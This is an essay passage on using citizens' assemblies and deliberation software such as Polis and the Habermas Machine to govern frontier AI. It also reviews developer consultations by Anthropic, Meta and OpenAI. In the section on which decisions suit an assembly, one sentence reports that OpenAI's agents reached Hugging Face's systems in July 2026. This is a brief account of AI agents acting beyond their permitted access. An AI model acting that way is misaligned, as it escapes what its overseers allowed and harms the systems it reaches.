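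Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

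The difference is easier to see with some invented numbers for how much a developer values each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. On average, slowing down is worth 4p to the developer, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The developer therefore does better by slowing down if p is above two-thirds. In this game, no one has to force the developer to slow down if it can be confident enough that its rival will too.

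Landemore and Tang call the means of creating this confidence an assurance mechanism, and they think it needs verification and a witness that all parties find credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help with verification. But the developers engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so Landemore and Tang doubt that their reports would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They turn to a citizens' assembly because its members would work for neither side.

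Their argument depends on the players' preferences. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every value of p. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and even a perfect witness would not change what the developer did. A company or government that thinks catastrophe unlikely, or values supremacy highly, could well have these preferences.

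Some evidence supports the more hopeful version. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Neither is much evidence about governments. President Trump objected that new restrictions would benefit China, which could mean either that he feared China would cheat or that he wanted the lead for its own sake. A witness could help only if he feared cheating.

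### Trust and the right to decide

An oversight body that verifies what developers do needs trust more than legitimacy. If China's government asks whether an American developer has paused a training run, it wants a true answer, and having the right to rule others does not make anyone's answer more accurate. International nuclear inspectors already do similar work without being elected or chosen by lot. A panel of engineers chosen by both governments might reassure them more than 100 ordinary people would, because the engineers could read the training records themselves. Rose also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails.

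Assembly members would have to rely on evaluators for the technical facts, but they could insist on seeing the evidence and notice attempts to hide a finding. A large group whose members change is also harder to bribe than a small inspectorate. However, verification would be only as good as the access that companies and governments allowed.

Legitimacy matters once the assembly sets the pace of AI development as well as watching it, because its decisions would then burden other people, such as patients waiting for a new medicine. Landemore and Tang propose that the public “set the pace”, which requires a right to decide, but their stag-hunt argument supports only the need for a credible witness.

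Independence from governments would also be hard to achieve. Organisers could not safely recruit and interview people in an authoritarian state without its permission, and members from that state might fear punishment when they returned home. A rival government could doubt whether they were speaking freely. If the organisers left such countries out, the assembly would exclude much of humanity, and the governments of those countries would probably not trust it.

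A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had given governments a larger role. It proposed three tiers, beginning with a rapid online consultation run by AI models and then an online debate between people. In the third tier, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed their results into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore wanted the United Nations to convene the global assembly, because only public authorities could supply official standing, public money and a commitment to act. The resulting AI constitution would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners can cite. This is a realistic account of what an assembly without a state could achieve, but such a constitution would not stop a developer willing to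 accept damage to its reputation.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

One Project's *How to Make AI* argues that the public should set AI's rules through citizens' assemblies and similar processes instead of “popularity-contest elections”. A more cautious essay, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs that such a broad proposal combines:

- An assembly can say what society values and how much risk it will accept, because this requires judgement about common purposes and there is usually time to think.
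- It should not diagnose a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.
- It should not manage an emergency, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do in one.
- It can review afterwards whether officials kept to those limits.

An assembly that takes several weekends to meet would have been too slow to respond when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But an assembly held a year earlier might have recommended when a regulator could order a developer to shut down its agents, for how long, and what the regulator would have to publish. A later assembly could have checked whether the regulator followed those recommendations.

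Any limits an assembly set on officials would have to be specific. If it said only that officials may act against "serious and imminent" danger, the officials would decide what that meant, as they do under a vaguely worded statute. Members would need some training in the subject to write anything more precise. A review after the event could identify who failed, but could not undo the release of a dangerous model.

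The two recommended jobs also need different amounts of authority. Reviewing past conduct is close to what a jury does when it applies a law that an elected parliament made. Deciding how much risk a country should accept is closer to making the law. Assemblies are well suited to this second job because it depends on values, but it also gives people outside the assembly the most reason to question its authority. The essay's division of labour would be easier to justify if parliament voted on an assembly's risk limits before they took effect.

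*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council with a narrower task. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would choose the principles that developers use to train their models. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and would select three constitutions from drafts by developers, research organisations, and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the drafts and test how models trained on them behave, but would not choose between them.

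A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train the models it sold to the government on one of the three. The council would need less authority than a body that halts training runs, because other developers could ignore the council and a government may set conditions on what it buys. Frazier expects large companies and other users to prefer the same models, which would extend the council's influence well beyond the government.

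The organisers would still have a lot of control. Experts from government and industry would write the briefing, and members could choose only among texts that others had submitted. The 100,000-signature route would probably favour organised campaigns. Frazier's council would have no say over whether a developer may train a model. If its choices spread through the market, people in other countries would use models that followed the preferences of 100 Americans.

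### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide. Like Habermas, she thinks people rule themselves only if they can see the laws they live under as ones they have reason to accept. An assembly's members hear evidence, argue and change their minds, but everyone else would have to obey their conclusions without having done any of this. Lafont calls this “blind deference”.

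Lafont doubts that outsiders can know they would have reached an assembly's conclusions, even if its members resemble everyone else. Deliberation is useful because it changes people's views, so by the end the members no longer think like the population they came from. They also rarely agree completely. If an assembly votes 60 to 40 for a strict limit on training runs, an outsider who opposes the limit cannot tell whether she would have been among the 60 or the 40 if she had taken part.

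Lafont, in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, compares the belief that assembly members stand for the people with the populist idea that a leader embodies them. In both cases, someone claims to speak for others because he is like them, without their authorisation. She also distinguishes political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference. Publishing all of an assembly's papers would help with the informational kind but would not give outsiders any control over the decision. In a second reply to critics, Lafont criticises the assembly's lack of accountability. Its members go home afterwards, and voters cannot dismiss them for a bad decision.

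Her position leaves room for assemblies that advise the public. *Lafont* (2020), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes a 2015 article in which she argued that using assemblies generally to shape policy would reduce legitimacy. She prefers to use them to start or improve wider debate, for instance by drawing attention to a neglected danger or testing an opinion most people hold without much thought. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains that she criticises rule by experts and by simple majorities on similar grounds, so her argument does not favour a technical regulator over an assembly.

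Her objection is especially serious for frontier AI. If people outside an assembly can accept its conclusions only after hearing and comparing the arguments and raising their own objections, the assembly needs the public debate it was supposed to replace. This may not matter much in a country whose newspapers and politicians take up the assembly's report. But a world assembly would have to reach people who follow different media in different languages, and most of them might never hear that it had met.

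Critics have replied that no government could meet Lafont's standard. A strict reading of Habermas's theory has the same problem. Their reply weakens the demand that everyone should personally endorse a halt order, but voters still have less control over an assembly chosen by lot than over a parliament, because they can dismiss a member of parliament who decides badly.

*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one to supply some of that control. People could follow a bill as it moved between the two, and the elected chamber could stop it. This is a good solution for a country that already has an elected parliament, but a global assembly could not use it because no elected chamber represents the same people.

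Landemore's own view of legitimacy gives more weight to equality. In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, she argues that a lottery treats citizens as equals because each has the same chance of being selected. She would also let people outside the assembly contribute ideas and call referendums. Similarly, her three-tier plan of August 2026 would involve many more people before the final assembly met. Tang also told OpenAI, in a meeting recorded by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that a global deliberation would need randomly selected assemblies alongside two other methods.

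In this reply, Landemore accepts much of Lafont's point, because she no longer relies on the assembly alone. She also concedes that the first tier would have “limited legitimacy”, since users of AI models are not a fair sample of humanity. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect process, but it does not explain why the people left out should have accepted the result in the meantime. Frontier AI might also leave less time for correction.

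### Whether people outside accept the results

Survey experiments partly support Landemore. In 2023 Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere published a study of 3,102 people in Belgium, who read about different ways of making a political decision. Respondents expressed more political support when the government fully adopted an assembly's recommendations than when elected politicians decided alone. When the government rejected the recommendations, they expressed less support than when politicians decided alone. People who take no part in an assembly can therefore think better of a decision because an assembly made it, but a government that ignores an assembly may end up with less support than if it had never convened one.

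Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues published less encouraging results from a survey in 15 Western European countries the same year. Support for assemblies was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of elites. But it also depended on whether respondents expected the assembly to reach the result they wanted. A halt order would have obvious losers, and their acceptance matters most.

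Both studies measure sociological legitimacy, which is only part of Lafont's question. If people approve of an assembly without knowing its reasons, she could call that blind deference too. Respondents were also judging assemblies in their own countries, so the results are weak evidence of how Americans would respond to a limit set by a hundred people from around the world.

Referendums are a more demanding test, because people outside an assembly can examine its proposal and reject it. In British Columbia, an assembly of about 160 people recommended a new voting system in 2004. Almost 58 per cent of voters supported it the following year, just short of the 60 per cent required. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues found that voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. This fits both sides of the argument, since the assembly persuaded people,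 but mainly those whom public debate had reached.

In 2018 two-thirds of Irish voters chose to end the constitutional ban on abortion, after a citizens' assembly had recommended a change. In March 2024 voters rejected amendments on the family and on care by large margins. A different assembly had called for changes in these areas, although the government altered its wording. Irish voters therefore did not simply defer to their assemblies. They could hear the arguments in a national campaign and then vote. A global AI assembly would have no such campaign or vote.

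### Assemblies already held on AI

The assemblies held on AI so far have mostly dealt with problems that a national government can act on. Taiwan's produced the clearest result. Tang, who helped to organise it, reports that 85 per cent of the members agreed to the final package and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature supported the package, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year. The drop followed new legislation, so it is better evidence for the law than for choosing members by lot. The subject was also much less divisive than a limit on training runs would be, because almost nobody defends fraudulent advertising.

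The Taiwanese assembly also depended on an elected legislature. The assembly's members supplied a proposal that had held up in debate among strangers, and the legislature made it law. Lafont's objection applies only weakly here, because citizens could still vote against the parties that passed the law.

Belgium opened a 60-member citizens' panel on AI while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel first met in Brussels in February 2024, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Negotiators had agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act two months earlier, so the panel came too late to influence the Union's main rules for frontier AI developers. After Belgium's presidency ended that June, it was also less clear which official the members could expect to answer to them.

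The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, surveyed residents of French-speaking Switzerland about AI and then held an assembly in 2025. The members met in person for four full days and wrote proposals for political authorities and the wider community. The centre says the panel was as representative as practical constraints allowed. Some people can give up four days more easily than others. The university also develops AI models, so the choice of witnesses needed particular care.

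Participants in an assembly described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* made more specific demands. They wanted a law requiring any private company that uses NHS Scotland's data to show a public benefit, and they asked the UK government to clarify who is legally responsible when an AI-informed medical decision causes harm. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deal with questions of responsibility. But the recommendations concern patients' data and care within one health service, which are much easier to define than the worldwide effects of a training run.

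### The Citizens' Track

The campaign for a Citizens' Track on AI Governance tries to connect local assemblies like these to the United Nations. It grew out of earlier work on a global assembly. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, and its partners published a paper on global citizen deliberation, and Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, announced a debate on its five proposals. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly was launched in New York that September with the support of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It was to begin with climate change and turn to AI in early 2026, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

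*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) set out the newer plan in July 2026, as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes its three parts. International forums would consult people directly, communities would hold their own assemblies, and a “docking point” would carry views and replies between the two. The campaign can draw on the first global citizens' track on climate, which began at COP30 in 2025, and on a collection of more than 80 cases of public participation in AI that Connected by Data (2026) helped to publish.

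This plan answers Lafont better than a single world assembly does, because far more people would take part and they could argue in their own languages. In its paper, DemocracyNext also argues for local and regional engagement over a global assembly. But hundreds of local meetings would produce conflicting recommendations. Whoever ran the docking point would have to summarise them, and would therefore decide which disagreements reached the diplomats. People in the local meetings would need some way to check the summary.

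The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* quotes campaigners who argue that without public participation, efforts to govern AI “will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash”. Legitimacy and backlash are separate concerns, since a consultation could prevent a backlash without giving anyone the right to decide. About 30 organisations support the campaign, but in September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The UN dialogue cannot bind anyone, so regulators and developers would not have to respond to what an assembly sent through the Citizens' Track.

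## Software and AI for large-scale deliberation

Hundreds of local meetings about AI would produce more arguments than any diplomat could read, and a worldwide consultation would produce far more. Software can sort contributions on that scale. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also translate them, summarise them and draft compromises. If these tools let people in Ghana, Japan and the United States join a single discussion of when a regulator should halt a training run, they might supply some of the common debate about frontier AI that is now missing.

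Much depends on whether participants look for statements that most of them accept or respond to one another's reasons. Existing tools are much better at finding such statements than at getting people to respond to each other.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source website that shows where a large group of people agree and disagree. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works:

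1. An organiser posts a question and can add a few opening statements.
2. Participants see other people's statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of their own.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
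4. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people with similar votes are close together, then divides them into between two and five groups.
5. It can then rank the statements by how much all the groups agree with them.

Because the groups come from votes, a nurse in Ghana and an engineer in California could belong to the same one. This partly solves a problem with Dryzek's theory, under which an unelected person would have to decide which ways of seeing an issue are significant.

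Participants can vote on a statement or write another, but they cannot reply to one. Statements must also be shorter than 140 characters, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, so people have little room to give reasons for their views.

Taiwan has used Polis on national questions such as the regulation of Uber and the sharing of sexual images without consent. After participants vote, officials and community representatives hold live-streamed meetings to turn the points of agreement into recommendations, which the government often uses in new laws, according to *The Consensus Algorithm*. In 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to help plan its next 25 years. Both governments already had the authority to act on what they learned.

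### How Polis scores agreement

To rank statements, Polis first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

(agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's group-informed consensus score.

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements and the software divides them into groups of 80 and 20. Under statement A, a regulator could halt any training run it considers dangerous. Under statement B, developers would have to show the regulator their test results.

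| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 74% | 73/82 × 3/22 = 0.12 |
| B | 48 | 13 | 61% | 49/82 × 14/22 = 0.38 |

A has more support, but B ranks higher because it appeals to both groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority, and that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well by uniting against it.

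That protection also gives the 20 people a veto, whether they are patients who need a new medical model or a developer's employees who have agreed to vote together. ICANN's worldwide election showed how readily companies and governments organise voters when an online vote matters, and a Polis vote on halting training runs would give them a similar reason to do so.

The ranking also depends on how the software draws the groups, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. Suppose it had divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with 37 supporters of A in each. A would then score (38/52)², or 0.53. B, with 30 supporters in one group and 31 in the other, would score 0.37, so A would overtake B without anyone changing their vote.

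Multiplying the groups' support rates can even favour the less evenly supported of two statements. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) give an example with two groups that make up 70 and 30 per cent of the participants. A statement that 60 per cent of each group supports scores 0.36 without the extra 1 and 2. A statement with the same overall support, but from everyone in the small group and only 43 per cent of the large one, scores 0.43.

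Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, their method splits participants by whether they approved of another statement in the discussion and checks whether both sides like the one being scored. It repeats this for every other statement and averages the results. In their tests, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. An oversight body that used such a tool should publish the votes and the formula, so that critics could see whether a different grouping would have changed the outcome.

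### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that people have written, but the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, writes new ones. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

Groups of about five people each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The software treated these predictions as votes to pick the most promising drafts. Participants then ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

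To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals and had no criticism of their drafts to help them revise. The result therefore does not show that the machine would do better than an experienced facilitator.

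People's opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise among another 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Those people could not reply to one another, so the experiment did not compare mediation with debate.

The system's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, participants' own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

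The 5,734 participants were all in the United Kingdom. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the whole sample as representative, but most participants came from an online research platform, and the researchers chose only 200 to match the country's population. These 200 met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023, without hearing from experts. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. This is good evidence that a language model can help small groups in one country find wording they like, but weak evidence that it can do so for people who live under different governments and disagree about whether a foreign regulator should halt an AI model.

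### Criticism and later uses

Some critics think the Habermas Machine was built for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that maximising consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, since he did not make agreement its goal. The paper also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the designers' choices of target, training data and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A designer who wanted to help people understand their disagreements better would have made different choices.

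*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, including several of the system's creators, analyses the earlier experiments without reporting a new trial. They note that participants never dealt with each other directly, which may have made them more candid but gave them little opportunity to build trust. The groups also never had more than about five people. With a thousand people, a system designed to win the widest approval might produce something too bland to be useful, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions it summarised.

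Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten tables, and then combine the clusters. People could inspect the text at each stage and see where their view had been dropped. But if only 20 of the 1,000 held a view, most would be the only person at their table who did, and their view would have to make it through three rounds of drafting.

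They also warn that the system assumes people are sincere. Participants in the experiments gained nothing if their side won, but a developer facing a possible halt order could gain a great deal by coaching supporters to write whatever moved the group statement in its favour.

Governments have begun to use language models for a simpler job, summarising what the public tells them. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. California used it in a public discussion of how to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Weinberg thinks only AI can do such detailed analysis on a large scale, but warns that summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and omit unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments concern one immigrant neighbourhood,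 a summary may put them in a general category such as "community impact". He wants participants to see how the software classified their comments and to be able to report mistakes.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI has reduced the mediator's work but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow very large numbers of people to take part in name, but two people whose AI representatives had reached a compromise might never learn what the other thought.

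### Landemore's plan for a consultation run by AI companies

A global discussion also needs a way to reach people. In her August 2026 plan, Landemore argues that the heads of the AI companies may be best placed to organise one quickly. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June. Google's and Meta's assistants each have roughly as many. Landemore writes that no government, broadcaster or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once.

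Landemore would prefer assemblies that meet in person, but she fears there may not be time for them. Her plan has three stages. In the first, companies would use their models to survey users about what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, with separate results for regions that disagree.

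Some evidence suggests that the first step is practical. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But interviewing people one at a time is closer to a detailed poll than a debate, because no user hears another's answers.

A billion users are only about one person in eight worldwide. Landemore concedes that this sample is biased. The bias probably favours AI, because the sample excludes people who avoid chatbots, and more users would not remove it. She also accepts that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

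Her other concession is more serious for oversight. If one model wrote the draft, the explanation of it would come from a company with an interest in the result. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft so that outsiders can see which positions they considered and dropped. This would expose some errors, but she admits that a few companies would still control all the models. Those companies might all prefer a constitution that said a lot about how chatbots should behave and little about who may stop a training run.

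An independent body could reduce this conflict of interest by writing the questions and publishing the answers without names, so that universities could summarise them again with other software. The companies would then supply only the connection to their users. A US government order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 could still shut foreigners out of a consultation halfway through.

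### Where language models belong in democracy

Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal have argued that building AGI requires public permission, but Lazar is sceptical about using language models to obtain it. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) propose keeping the models well away from formal democratic decisions and using them to improve informal public debate.

Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that the losing side has less reason to accept an outcome written by a language model than one decided by majority vote. After a vote, the losers can see how the votes produced the result. They cannot inspect how a language model got from everyone's opinions to the final text, which might be different the next time, and they cannot rule out bias or tampering. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics has a shortage of proposals, and they suspect that people approve of some AI-written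 compromises because vague wording hides their disagreement.

Polis does fairly well by this standard. Anyone with the votes can recalculate its scores, although few people could explain how it drew the groups. The Habermas Machine does worse because a model writes the drafts and predicts people's preferences, but participants at least rank the results themselves. The first stage of Landemore's plan is the weakest of the three, since companies' models would ask the questions and write the text. No court could enforce the resulting constitution, but it would have more force than an ordinary contribution to debate because she wants refusal to take part to have consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research.

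Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about other uses. Language models could translate a debate, explain official documents in simpler words, help moderate online discussions, and choose what people see on social media in ways that discourage extremism. They also see potential in forums such as Recursive Public, a 2023 project that used Polis and language models to find out which questions about AI people most wanted to discuss. They say current models are not yet reliable enough for this work, but they expect researchers could train and test models for it.

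The boundary between informal debate and formal decisions is hard to enforce. Suppose a regulator receives 50,000 comments on how much risk should justify a halt, and its officials read only an AI summary. Officials would still make the decision, but the model would determine which objections they knew about. Lazar and Manuali cite a 2023 analysis of comments to a US agency on AI policy, in which language models often made subtle but significant changes to what people had said. They would accept AI summaries of consultations if the models met a higher standard than human summarisers. They want this higher standard partly because nobody can hold a model accountable for its mistakes. Officials could partly address that concern by reading a random sample of the original comments and signing the summary themselves.

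### Accepting a statement and answering a reason

Almost everyone could agree that a regulator should halt a training run that poses an unacceptable risk. That statement would do very well on Polis, and a language model might well draft something like it, but it doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable, which is what people disagree about. A patient waiting for a new medicine and someone who fears a catastrophe could both vote for it and then disagree about the first halt order.

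To debate the matter, the patient would have to hear why the other person thinks the risk is too high and say whether that changes her mind. The other person would have to explain why patients should bear the harm of waiting. They might still disagree, but each would know what the decision required of the other. With the Habermas Machine, participants instead sent their criticisms to the software and got back a new statement. Lazar and Manuali think people who change their views through contact with an opponent gain something they cannot get from a system that predicts what they would accept.

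Software can also help people talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of an online platform at Stanford University, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether the group considered opposing arguments. In the second stage of Landemore's plan, AI would similarly moderate real-time discussions among people from different countries. Lazar and Manuali reply that cheap moderators do not remove the main obstacle, which is that few people will spend hours deliberating. They also suspect that people compromise more readily in person.

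If a billion people joined such discussions in groups of ten, there would be 100 million conversations, and each participant would hear from nine others. The groups would be discussing the same issue at the same time, which meets two of Eder and Kantner's three conditions for a shared debate. But people in Ohio would hear an argument made in Accra only if it was passed on to them. Software could send a strong objection from one group to another in the speaker's own words, with a translation, and return the reply. That would be closer to a common debate than a single statement approved by a billion people, though whoever ran the software would still choose which objections to pass on.

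## What public input changes in an oversight body's decisions

An oversight body that asks for public input can still ignore a strong objection. The effect of the input depends on who has control at five points:

1. Who sets the question. A regulator choosing a risk limit for training runs might ask the public how it should explain its halt orders, and never ask how much risk should justify one.
2. Who takes part. The regulator might hear from a random sample, from anyone who writes in, or from ten organisations it already knows.
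3. How the answers become a result. Someone has to sort, merge and count them, and can lose a minority's objection along the way.
4. Who decides.
5. Who must explain a refusal. A regulator that rejects the public's advice may owe a written reason, or nothing at all.

A body that controls all five points gains little authority by asking the public. It can choose a safe question and a friendly audience, then ignore the answer if it is still unwelcome. Losing control of even one point can matter. For example, a regulator that must publish its reasons for rejecting the answer gives a court or a newspaper something specific to challenge.

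The best-documented experiments with public input on AI come from developers, which write the rules for their own models.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited Americans to “Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!” (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because such people had given poor data in trials. Participants voted on Polis, which favours statements that appeal to every opinion group, and could add rules of their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed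 1,127 statements.

The researchers' own choices then shaped the result. They cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot had no means of doing so. That was reasonable in 2023 but would be harder to defend for an agent that can send emails. They kept the 95 ideas with the highest scores, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, and reworded them as training instructions.

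Finally, they trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's version did not specifically mention. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. The public's principles plausibly reduced the bias, but this is unproven because the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

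Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code, so outsiders can recalculate which statements qualified. But they have to rely on Anthropic for the effect on a product. Anthropic says it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Democratic AI is Possible* also counts one clause that reached a deployed model.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that constitution with *Claude's Constitution*, a 79-page text by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). Anthropic treats it as the "final authority" on how its model Claude should behave, and says that publishing it helps people give useful feedback. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) objects that the new text never refers to the 2023 experiment and uses none of its lessons. The first complaint is easy to check, but the second is less certain because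 the new text could express an idea from the public in different words. Abiri also describes the 50 per cent overlap as 50 per cent divergence, but two lists can share only half their items without contradicting each other.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta let participants discuss their views with one another, whereas participants in Anthropic's exercise could vote on a remark but not reply to it. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, in four separate national deliberations that Meta organised with Stanford University. Another 1,108 people formed a control group. Democracy Technologies, which observed the event, puts the number of participants at over 800. Its reporter heard one person call romantic chatbots creepy and then concede that they might do less harm than prostitution, after which several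 others asked to speak.

According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum shaped some of the company's “most foundational choices” about its AI products. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots could use past conversations as long as users knew about it, and Meta says this guided its approach to chatbot memory. It also credits the forum with influencing user notifications and a more neutral default style.

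These claims are specific, but Meta does not say what it would have done without the forum. A company that wants to sell personalised products would probably have given its chatbots a memory anyway. Stanford's published results show what participants wanted, but outsiders cannot see how much those views influenced Meta's product design.

In November 2025, Stanford extended the method to several companies at once. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Academics and campaign groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, so the companies had less control over what participants learned. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more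 open to it if users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but doesn't name any product that changed because of them. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams, including the one behind Recursive Public, $100,000 each to design and test ways of collecting and combining opinions. OpenAI did not commit to adopting the results. It then set up its own team to continue the work.

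That team has concentrated on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The company ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which led to some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort in August 2025, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

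Each participant considered five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec.

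The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the figure. Participants never reviewed the Spec itself, and OpenAI chose the requests. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model's rankings might have matched participants' partly because of that training, regardless of the Spec's content.

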